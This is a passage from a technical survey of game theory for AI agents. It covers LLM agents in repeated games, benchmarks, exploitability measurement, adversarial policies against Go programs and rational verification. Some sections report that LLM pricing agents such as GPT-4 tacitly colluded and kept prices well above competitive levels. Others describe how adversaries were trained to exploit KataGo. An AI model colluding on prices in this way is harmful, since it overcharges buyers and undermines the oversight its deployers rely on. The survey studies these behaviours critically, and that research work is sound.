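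The last rule matters because player 1 learns the result before player 2 and would like to abandon the procedure whenever the numbers differ. Under the rule, refusing only produces S, which player 1 was going to get anyway. The procedure is therefore faithful, since neither agent can improve its odds if the other picks at random, and both then have a reason to use the selected format.

Faithfulness gives the platform a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy does, because each agent's reason to comply depends on the others' compliance. For example, if player 2 always announces 0, player 1 can also pick 0 and get L every time. An agent in an ordinary second-price auction should bid its value no matter how the others behave, but an agent that helps to run the auction also has to trust the agents that check its work.

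## What language-model agents do in games

Payments and recommendations influence only agents that respond to payoffs. A regret-minimising algorithm does so by construction, but a prompted language model is not guaranteed to. A designer can ask the model to maximise a payoff, but then has to observe what it does. Most experiments so far use small games and between three and a few dozen runs per condition. Several use models that their makers have since replaced.

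### One round or many

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In the first, a network divides its capacity among agents in proportion to their bids, and each agent pays what it bids. If two agents both value the whole capacity at 2, an agent that bids $x_1$ against $x_2$ earns

$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1.$$

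In the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. This isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because either agent could earn about 1.21 by raising its bid to 0.35.

The second is a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. An agent that produces $x_1$ while the other produces $x_2$ earns $x_1(15 - x_1 - x_2)$. In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produced 3.75, each would earn 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by switching to 5.625.

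Yao and colleagues varied what the prompt told the agents about the length of the game.

| Instruction | Reported play |
|---|---|
| Maximise this round's payoff and ignore future rounds | Best responses, leading to Nash equilibrium |
| Maximise the total over a stated number of rounds | Slow changes that depend on the first action |
| No information about the number of rounds | Unstable play that varies with the model |
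| Maximise the total over ten rounds, with advice on cooperating | Bids far below the equilibrium |

They report the Nash play under the first instruction without giving data. For the last instruction, they show three ten-round trials of the bidding game, in which the agents' total payoff approached the maximum.

The researchers conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when the prompt covers several rounds and the game isn't zero-sum. But the advice in the last prompt included bidding "significantly lower than the Nash Equilibrium" as a signal, matching low bids and punishing high ones. The trials therefore show that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy written for it, but they are poor evidence that it would choose to cooperate by itself. The second prompt is a fairer test of that, and it mostly produced caution.

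One agent's written reasoning shows how much the advice matters. The agent had bid 0.1 against the other agent's 0.2 and earned 0.566. It decided to stay at 0.1 because it expected the other agent to see that matching the bid would give both of them 0.9. But the other agent was earning 1.13, so matching would lower its payoff by 0.23 in that round. That expectation makes sense mainly if the other agent has received similar advice.

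The network's owner might also object to calling this cooperation. The agents divide the capacity exactly as they would in equilibrium, but the owner's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2.

The Cournot runs show more about how agents react to each other, although Yao and colleagues don't state which prompt they used. Both agents started at 5. Agent 1 cut its production to 4 and then to 3.75, agent 2 followed, and both were at 3.75 by round 5. When the experimenters made the opponent produce 5.625 in round 6, agent 1 responded with 5, slightly above its best response of 4.69. It returned to 3.75 once the opponent had cut back to 2.5. Near the end, one agent raised its production to 4.5, and the quantities played in the last round included 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

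When everyone knows which round is last, the only equilibrium without empty threats is to produce 5 in every round. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. The agents departed from this prediction for most of the game but moved towards it at the end.

Yao and colleagues describe this play with a formula in which each agent maximises its own payoff plus $\theta$ times the others' payoffs, minus a penalty with weight $\gamma$ for differences between their actions. For example, an agent that produces 4 against 5 has a $\theta$ of 0.4 if $\gamma$ is zero. However, each action gives only one equation for the two unknown weights. For the response to 5.625, they set $\theta$ to 0 and get a $\gamma$ of 1, but a $\theta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 1.9 fit equally well. The formula summarises the runs, and showing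 that it predicts anything would require new ones.

Cooperation also broke down in two situations. The agents switched abruptly to best responses when their valuations differed greatly. Agents in larger groups played erratically when they saw only the total of everyone's actions, even though that total is all an agent needs to work out its payoff.

### What it means to beat Nash

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-shot games without communication between agents. The thirteen models were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, both hosted by their makers, and eleven open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In the two-player games, each agent's prompt contained the payoff table, an instruction to maximise its own reward, and a statement that its counterpart was running the same model. The agent answered with a probability for each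 action. The experimenters rotated the action labels so that a model that always favours the first option wouldn't appear to coordinate.

They scored the agents' total payoff $a$ as

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N, \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the total payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, $O$ is the highest total in the table and $W$ is the lowest. A score of 0 matches that equilibrium, 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 is the worst.

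Whether a high score is consistent with Nash equilibrium depends on the game. In the format game, $N$ is 11/6, the total in the mixed equilibrium, while $O$ is 8 and $W$ is −4. Two agents that both choose L are in equilibrium and score 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, $N$ is 2 and $O$ is 6. Agents that play the only equilibrium score 0, and any higher score means that at least one agent sometimes chose a dominated action.

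| Game | Play that scores 0 | Play that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Format game | The mixed equilibrium | Either pure equilibrium |
| Modified format game, where L always earns 4 | Both choose L, an equilibrium | Both choose S, a better equilibrium |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect, the only equilibrium | Both cooperate, not an equilibrium |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and Battle of the Sexes. A designer who wants high joint payoffs should prefer higher scores in all of these games, but one who relies on agents playing dominant strategies should prefer low scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

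Sinishaw and colleagues connect the cooperation with Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. If two agents reason identically, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so only the outcomes where their choices match seem worth comparing. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent takes the other's choice as fixed. The superrationality argument gives no reason to cooperate with another company's model. The experimenters always told agents that they faced a copy, so the results don't show how much of the cooperation depended on knowing this.

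Identical reasoning also makes it harder for agents to choose different actions. In games that reward doing so, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes. In the format game, two copies with that score would clash about 94 per cent of the time, as they would if each nearly always chose its own preferred format.

The open-weight models also played games between two teams of two or three agents. In games with two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best. DeepSeek reached 0.59 in games where each team needs enough members to choose an action. Eight of the other nine models scored below Nash in coordination games, congestion games and "best shot" games, where only the highest effort counts. In games with three actions, nearly every model scored below Nash in nearly every type of game.

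Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of the cost. The poor team results therefore come from small models, most of which had achieved only partial gains with one partner. It is unknown whether the stronger models would still coordinate in larger groups.

### When cooperation costs the agents money

Agents that habitually cooperate can end up worse off than in any equilibrium. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute to a shared target and, if the group misses it, lose whatever they have kept with probability $p$. Each player starts with 40. Reaching the target leaves each with 20 in equilibrium. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$. When $p$ is below 0.5, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium, and at $p = 0.2$ it leaves each player with an expected 32.

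The table gives the share of games in which copies of a model earned less than they would have in the worst equilibrium.

| Model | Risk above 0.5 (40 games) | Risk below 0.5 (50 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 93% | 100% |

Claude and Gemini never fell below the worst equilibrium when the risk was high and always fell below it when the risk was low, as one would expect of agents that pay regardless of the risk. An experiment with only high risks would have made them look like good strategists. Qwen failed at high risk because its copies paid but still missed the target, while Grok's copies paid too much.

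Newer models are much stronger players, but tournament ratings don't measure how closely they follow an equilibrium. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives 39 models Elo ratings, which rise as a player beats others. GPT-6 Astra is rated about 700 in both bargaining and the board game Lines of Action, while Claude Opus 4.7 is below 200 in both. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 500 points above its opponent will earn about 95 per cent of the available score. But an agent can earn a high rating by exploiting weak opponents, which the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors can't do.

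### Computing a mixture without playing it

An agent may know the equilibrium and still not play it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In this version, one of the first player's winning outcomes is worth more than the other, so the second player, Column, should randomise unevenly between Left and Right.

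Of 20 sampled replies in which Claude Haiku 5.5 played Column, 17 stated Column's equilibrium probabilities correctly. The replies then gave other reasons for choosing an action. Ten chose Left for the sake of the players' joint earnings, nine chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, and one chose Right for both reasons. The even split in this sample may not reflect how often the model chooses each action. But choosing Right because it has the larger probability is a clear mistake. If that probability is 4/5, an opponent can predict an agent that always chooses Right and win every round.

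Older models showed similar problems. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) cites two 2025 studies, by Silva and by Vidler and Walsh, in which language models chose some throws in rock-paper-scissors more often than others. It also cites an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 rarely learned to take turns in a repeated Battle of the Sexes.

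A designer can easily fix some of this by asking the model for probabilities and having ordinary code draw the action from them. Sinishaw and colleagues also asked for probabilities. The fix helps only if the model's probabilities are right, and two of the 20 Haiku replies gave a probability of one half where the correct probabilities were uneven.

### Language models as competing sellers

The same model may play an equilibrium against one opponent and depart from it against another. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found this in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* with GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Each firm in their simulated markets chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. The agents saw past production, prices and profits, but not the equations linking them.

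GPT-4 reached the Nash equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 periods on average, when its opponent always played its Nash equilibrium strategy. Against the same opponent, GPT-4o reached it in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. GPT-4 also reached it in all three runs against an opponent that best-responded to the previous period.

In nine runs of 300 periods each, two GPT-4 agents often produced much less than in the Nash equilibrium, sometimes only half as much. Average prices ranged from 110 to over 180 per cent of the Nash price, and prices sometimes reached double the Nash price. Profits were usually higher than in equilibrium, though the two agents didn't always share the gain evenly.

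Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents colluded deliberately. The agents kept their investments close to the optimum, and best-responding firms would have got to the equilibrium in about three steps from every state the agents reached. But those firms would know the profit formula, which GPT-4 didn't. GPT-4's success against the two scripted opponents is better evidence that it could find a profitable response, though a fixed opponent is easier to learn about than another language model whose behaviour keeps changing. The researchers didn't force one firm to raise its production in either analysis to see whether the other would punish it, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning agents.

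In a market with five firms of different sizes, prices averaged 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash price over three runs. The four largest firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and more than doubled its equilibrium profit. Prices fell when Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest firm's agent with a best-responder, and came close to the Nash level when they replaced the agents of the two largest firms, which together had 60 per cent of the market.

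Earlier experiments let the agents set prices directly. Deshpande and Jacobson's work builds on a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who found that language models could keep prices above the competitive level. Sun and Li describe a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which, without communicating, firms run by GPT-4 settled on prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. When the firms could exchange messages, they approached the cartel price faster.

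These experiments matter because language models are easier to deploy as sellers than Q-learning programs are. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that Q-learning often needs long training and may let competitors exploit a seller, whereas language models can work in many markets from written instructions. As with Q-learning, high prices don't show that the agents are in equilibrium, because the agents may never have tried the profitable deviations.

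Real competitors also differ from one another more than experimental agents do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that existing studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents in highly stylised markets. Two companies may use different models, give them different information, or ask for profits over different periods. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in periods could matter a great deal, since changing the horizon in the prompt changed how the agents played.

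### Changes that should make no difference

A solution concept depends only on the game, so agents that follow one should play the same way when the game is translated or its payoffs are rescaled. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues tested this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now superseded. They had copies of each model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. They also multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

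GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, while Mistral Large defected less. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Switching languages often reversed which models did well. In Vietnamese with the smallest penalties, Claude seems to have misread the scale and treated larger penalties as better.

The measured cooperation rates need caution because the results treat the payoff numbers as penalties, while the method section describes them as rewards. Reading them as rewards would swap the cooperative and selfish options. The differences between languages and scales are still a problem for a designer, because no change in the agents' incentives explains them.

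Huynh and colleagues also ran a public goods game with three agents. Each could keep 10 or put it into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. Even with the highest multiplier, a contributor gets back only 9.67 of its 10, so keeping the money is dominant in a single round. Yet about 40 to 60 per cent of agents contributed at first, and contributions were generally higher when the multiplier was higher. Contributions declined over the ten rounds, more steeply in Vietnamese than in English. The agents thus responded sensibly to incentives but did not play the equilibrium.

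### Prompting a model to follow a concept

The simplest way to get agents to follow a solution concept is to instruct them to. Yao and colleagues say that most models can follow an instruction to best-respond to a given payoff function. Describing an agent's character can also have a strong effect. When Huynh and colleagues gave all three agents in the public goods game selfish personalities, GPT-4o never contributed, and the other two models contributed only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The selfish personalities brought play close to the equilibrium, at least in a game where selfishness and equilibrium recommend the same action.

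In the format game, two agents that each insist on their preferred format will always clash. Instructing them to best-respond doesn't specify which equilibrium to choose. Prompts that work in one game can do harm in another, as Hayler and colleagues found with their instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

### Leaving the calculation to code

A designer can instead give the model only part of the decision. Sun and Li simulated commuters with DeepSeek-V3.1, using one agent to represent everybody making the same trip. Each agent kept a mixed strategy over routes, and its probabilities determined how many of its commuters took each one. The benchmark was user equilibrium, in which no commuter can shorten their trip if only they change routes.

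Sun and Li ran the simulation for 50 days on three road networks. When the model rewrote its own probabilities, traffic usually kept oscillating. On one network, a version that first asked which routes to favour did settle near equilibrium. In their alternative, the model only names the routes it wants to use more, and code makes the change. On day $t$, one such rule multiplies every route's probability by $1-\eta$ and divides the remaining $\eta$ among the favoured routes in proportion to their current probabilities, where

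$$\eta = \frac{1}{3+t}.$$

If two routes are at 50 per cent each, favouring one raises it to 67 per cent on day 0 but only to 52 per cent on day 27. These shrinking steps brought traffic close to equilibrium on all three networks, with little further change after about ten days.

A conventional rule that favoured the fastest route and used the same step sizes did about as well, so the equilibrium did not depend on the language model. The language model contributed by interpreting information that is hard to turn into a single payoff, but its judgements could lead away from the designer's equilibrium. In one test with tolls, Sun and Li added a road that was slower and more expensive than an existing toll road. Almost nobody used it, but the existing toll road's share rose from 55 to 66 per cent, whereas their equilibrium model predicted no change. The prompt had encouraged human-like reasoning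 with limited rationality, so the result may be a useful simulation of people, but it also shows that stable play need not match the intended payoffs.

A designer could go further by having the model fill in a payoff table and passing it to an equilibrium solver. Code could then draw the action, which would prevent the mistake in the Haiku replies. But the designer would still need a rule for selecting among equilibria, and if the model misread the rules of the game, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the reworded auction, the solver would give an exact solution to the wrong game.

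### Training a model to resist exploitation

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, tried to build the desired behaviour into the model. They trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, two small open models, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated auction, two negotiation games and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. They first trained the models to imitate scripted strategies and then used reinforcement learning with the objective

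$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x.$$

Here $u$ is the agent's payoff, $e$ is how much a set of aggressive opponents gains against it, $c$ measures collusion and $x$ measures harm to others. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts. Reducing $e$ is closely related to playing an equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a two-player zero-sum game. The relation is weaker in the other games.

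The table shows the aggressive opponents' gain before any training and after the full procedure. Lower numbers are better.

| Game | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.625 → 0.625 | 5.000 → 1.250 |
| Auction | 0.146 → 0.021 | 0.042 → 0.125 |
| Negotiation over one issue | 0 → 2.000 | 1.500 → 0 |
| Negotiation over several issues | 0.063 → 0.141 | 0.781 → 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.211 → 0 | 0.705 → 0 |

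The result improved in five cases, got worse in four and stayed the same in one. Qwen reached zero in poker partway through training, but by the end its figure had risen to 0.847, worse than before training began. In Kuhn poker, the figure is based on only two scripted opponents, one of which the agent had also met in training, so other opponents might still exploit an agent that scores zero.

It isn't clear that the penalties caused the improvements, because Arumugam and colleagues didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning on payoffs alone. The penalty also has no effect in the algorithm they print. Their training method compares several attempts at the same game and rewards those that score above the average, but the printed algorithm subtracts the same penalty from every attempt. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, subtracting 2 from both leaves them just as far from their average.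 They recognise this problem and write that they compute the penalty separately for each attempt, but the printed algorithm doesn't do this.

Their results also don't show whether the training carries over to new games or unfamiliar opponents. They tested the models only on the five games used in training. They define a measure of performance against unfamiliar opponents but leave it out of their results tables. The Cournot experiments suggest that testing against different opponents matters, since GPT-4's play depended heavily on its opponent.

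## Testing and proving that agents follow the concept

Suppose the company behind player 2's agent says that the agent "plays Nash equilibrium". The company could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the code implements the concept, that the agent's strategy is close to an equilibrium, that the agent's past play is consistent with one, or that the whole system has some desirable property in every equilibrium.

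| Claim | What a tester needs | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code implements the concept | The agent's complete source code | Whether the code contains the right game |
| The strategy is close to equilibrium | The payoffs, and every agent's choice probabilities in every situation | How the agent does with other partners |
| Past play is consistent with equilibrium | A record of play, and the payoffs | What the agent does in situations that never arose |
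| The system has a property in every equilibrium | A model of the game and of the agents' goals | Whether the agents play an equilibrium at all |

Designers can check a program by reading its code if the program takes the first equilibrium on a shared list and plays its part. This doesn't work for a prompted language model, because nobody wrote down how the model chooses. Even correct code can still produce the wrong play. In the earlier example with a shared random seed, both programs drew correctly from the mixed equilibrium of the format game, but they clashed in one round out of six, whereas independent draws would have clashed in slightly more than half.

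### Measuring the gain from deviating

To measure how close a set of strategies is to equilibrium, a tester can work out how much each agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. Let $\pi$ be the strategies of all the agents. Agent $i$'s gain from its best deviation is

$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi).$$

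NashConv is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

If each agent in the format game tosses its own fair coin to choose a format, it earns 1 on average but could earn 1.5 by always choosing the format it prefers. Each could gain 0.5, so NashConv is 1.

| Play in the format game | Payoffs | Gains from deviating | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose L | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| The mixed equilibrium | 11/12, 11/12 | 0, 0 | 0 |
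| Both toss a fair coin | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses L, player 2 chooses S | −2, −2 | 5, 5 | 10 |

The coin-tossing agents earn more than the agents in the mixed equilibrium, even though their NashConv is higher. NashConv measures stability, so a designer who cares about payoffs has to measure those separately.

Researchers define the related term exploitability in slightly different ways. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide NashConv by the number of players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the largest gain any one player could get by deviating, and notes that the term traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Both definitions give 0.5 for the coin-tossing agents, but the second would give twice the first if only one agent could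 gain.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a single strategy also has an exploitability, which is how far its average payoff against the worst possible opponent falls below the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, where the value is zero, an agent that throws rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, loses an average of 0.1 points a round to an opponent that always throws paper. No opponent can do better on average, so the agent's exploitability is 0.1.

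The format game offers no such guarantee. An agent that always chooses L is in perfect equilibrium with a partner that does the same, but it gets −2 with a partner that chooses S. A low NashConv therefore applies only to the set of agents the tester measured.

### When a search for a better strategy finds nothing

Once the tester holds the other agents' strategies fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary optimisation problem with one decision-maker. In a small game, a computer can solve it by going through every situation. Timbers and colleagues did this in 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, which has six cards. In a large game, they train a program to beat the agent and record how much the program wins.

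When a program is trained to exploit an agent, its winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the true best response wins at least as much. A successful search proves that the agent is exploitable, but a failed one may only mean that the tester missed a strategy that works.

Timbers and colleagues tried this on poker strategies whose exploitability they already knew. Against a player that always calls, an opponent can win at most 2.33 big blinds a hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the game's two forced opening bets). Their trained program won 1.61, while local best response, a simpler method that looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets after that, won 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the maximum is 8.80, and the trained program won 8.71 while local best response won only 5.69. A tester using just one of these methods would have badly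 underestimated how exploitable one of the two players was.

Timbers and colleagues had a worse result in chess, where their trained program learned to beat an early version of a chess agent but not later ones. The later versions were still beatable, since even the finished agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. They think their program failed against the later versions because it never won a game, and so had nothing to learn from.

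Test results also depend on which moves the tester allows. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examined a poker program that planned for only a few bet sizes. When both methods were limited to those sizes, local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program, while an exact best response won 90. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403.

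Trained opponents are still useful for tracking an agent's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that programs trained to exploit Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, earned about 1 unit a round against an early version and 0.25 against later ones. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but a stronger search might have found strategies that earned more against the later versions.

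An upper bound requires either an exact calculation or a proof. *DeepStack* (2017), which presents a program for no-limit poker, proves that the program's exploitability is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon_E.$$

Here $d$ is the number of times the program re-solves the game during a hand, $T$ is the number of iterations in each re-solve, and $\epsilon_E$ is an upper bound on the error in its estimates of how good a position is. The constants $k$ and $j$ depend on the game. More computation shrinks the first term but not the second, so error in the estimates limits how tight the guarantee can be. Calculating a number for the guarantee requires knowing $k$, $j$ and $\epsilon_E$.

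### Poker, where researchers computed exploitability

In 2015, a group at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) extends the original article with results from actual play. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The group's program, Cepheus, played against itself and minimised a form of regret separately at each decision point. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines, and the strategy and its working data filled 10.9 terabytes.

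The researchers then computed how much a perfect opponent would win from Cepheus, and got 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. To judge whether this was small enough, they imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could hide an average advantage of up to

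$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds a hand, with 1.64 as the usual multiplier for a one-sided 95 per cent test. Even a perfect opponent couldn't reliably show in a lifetime that Cepheus falls short of equilibrium.

With Cepheus, the researchers could also compare exploitability with match results. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

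| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. An equilibrium strategy isn't tailored to its opponent's weaknesses, so a match against one reveals little about them. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands also has a margin of error of 31, which is larger than any loss in the table.

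Over two years of online play against people, Cepheus won 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 most active accounts on their results in half of their games and scored them on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't look strong. Cepheus still won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the top fifth, while professionals aim to win about 50 from weaker opponents.

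The same approach didn't carry over to no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes and the game has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Lisý and Bowling tested four leading programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top three entries had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of one another. But an opponent could win more than 3,180 thousandths per hand from each of the four programs tested, compared with 750 from a player that folds every hand.

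Programs for no-limit poker have since beaten professionals, but nobody has computed their exploitability in the full game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) notes that matches remained the main way to evaluate poker programs, even though they could take weeks to give a statistically significant result. It adds that the annual competition ended in 2018.

### Go, where new opponents kept winning

Nobody can compute a best response in Go, but many people took superhuman strength as a sign that Go programs had few weaknesses. Theory gave this belief some support, since idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested the belief by training an adversary only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights,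 which is roughly the access a customer has when running an agent on its own computer.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones and fail to detect that the whole ring was in danger. The new adversary won all 1,048 games without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million positions per move, KataGo without the rule lost 72 per cent of games.

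Amateurs can easily beat these adversaries. KataGo is therefore very strong but also highly exploitable, and nobody could have inferred its exploitability from its rating.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the result never lost to the original adversary. After retraining, the adversary won 92 per cent of games, using 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence. The developers later added newer attacks, but another adversary still won 56 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
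- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the final program beat all the adversaries from the earlier rounds. A new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. It lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary that used another form of the ring attack.

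The defences did make attacks require more resources, which exploitability alone wouldn't show. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns. A tester should therefore also report how much computation and access they needed to find the weakness.

Go favours the defender because its rules are fixed, it has few legal moves, and the winner is never in doubt. If a negotiation agent passes a search for weaknesses, its designer has less reason for confidence than KataGo's developers had, unless the game is small enough to check completely.

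### Proving what happens in equilibrium

Sometimes the designer wants to know about the system rather than any one agent, for example whether every request eventually gets an answer. Ordinary model checking tests such a property against everything the system could do. That is often too strict, because selfish agents could do many things that they have no reason to do. Rational verification tests the property only against equilibrium play, in four steps:

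1. Describe the system as a set of states, with the choices that each agent controls.
2. Write each agent's goal as a formula. Linear temporal logic, a common choice, adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.
3. Write the desired property as another formula.
4. Ask whether the property holds in some Nash equilibrium, or in every one.

Suppose two agents play the format game forever with deterministic strategies, and each has the goal that the formats match infinitely often. They both reach this goal in every equilibrium, because if the matches stopped, either agent could work out the other's choices in advance and match them. Only some equilibria have the stronger property that the formats always match from some round on. It holds when both agents always choose L, but it fails when they alternate between matching and clashing, which is also an equilibrium because both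 agents still reach their goals.

A designer who checks only whether a good equilibrium exists may be relying on agents to select it. When separate companies choose the agents, the designer usually needs every equilibrium to be good.

Goals of this kind are either met or not, so they can't express that player 1 prefers 5 to 3. *Mean-payoff games* can, because each agent in them maximises its long-run average payoff. Against a deterministic partner, either agent in the format game can match every choice and average at least 3. In equilibrium the two must therefore average at least 6 together. A match gives them 8 and a clash −4, so if they clash in a share $c$ of rounds,

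$$8 - 12c \ge 6, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c \le \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

If the agents can randomise, each can hold the other's payoff to 11/12, and the limit on clashes rises to 37/72 of rounds. A tool that considers only deterministic strategies would confirm a limit of one sixth, which the designer would be wrong to rely on for agents that randomise.

These checks take a lot of computation. With goals in linear temporal logic, the general problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so small additions to a model can make it impossible to check in practice. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) proves that the problem is easier for mean-payoff games, where deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies a temporal-logic property is PSPACE-complete. The memory required then grows only polynomially, though the time may still grow exponentially. The method computes the lowest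 payoff to which the other agents can hold each agent from each state. It then removes the moves where an agent could gain by deviating even if the others punished it, and searches what remains for a path with the desired property.

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents a tool called EVE, which takes a model and the agents' goals and checks whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. It can also produce the equilibrium strategies. PRISM-games, another model checker, handles games that involve chance, so it can check statements about probabilities and expected rewards.

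A designer who controls one agent can narrow the question to whether that agent's controller meets its objective for every rational response by the other agents. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies this problem and calls the controller the leader. For instance, if player 1's controller always chooses L, a rational player 2 will choose L too, and the formats match.

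All these proofs assume equilibrium play without establishing it. When the format game is played once without randomising, the formats match in every equilibrium, but two rational agents can still choose different formats because each may expect a different equilibrium. If the model omits the fact that player 2's program can produce only structured messages, the proof about player 1's controller is still correct, but the formats clash every time.

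A property can also hold in every equilibrium because there are none. Deterministic agents have no equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, so a tool would report both that player 1 wins in every equilibrium and that player 1 loses in every equilibrium. EVE can check whether an equilibrium exists, and a designer should run that check first.

### Auditing a record of play

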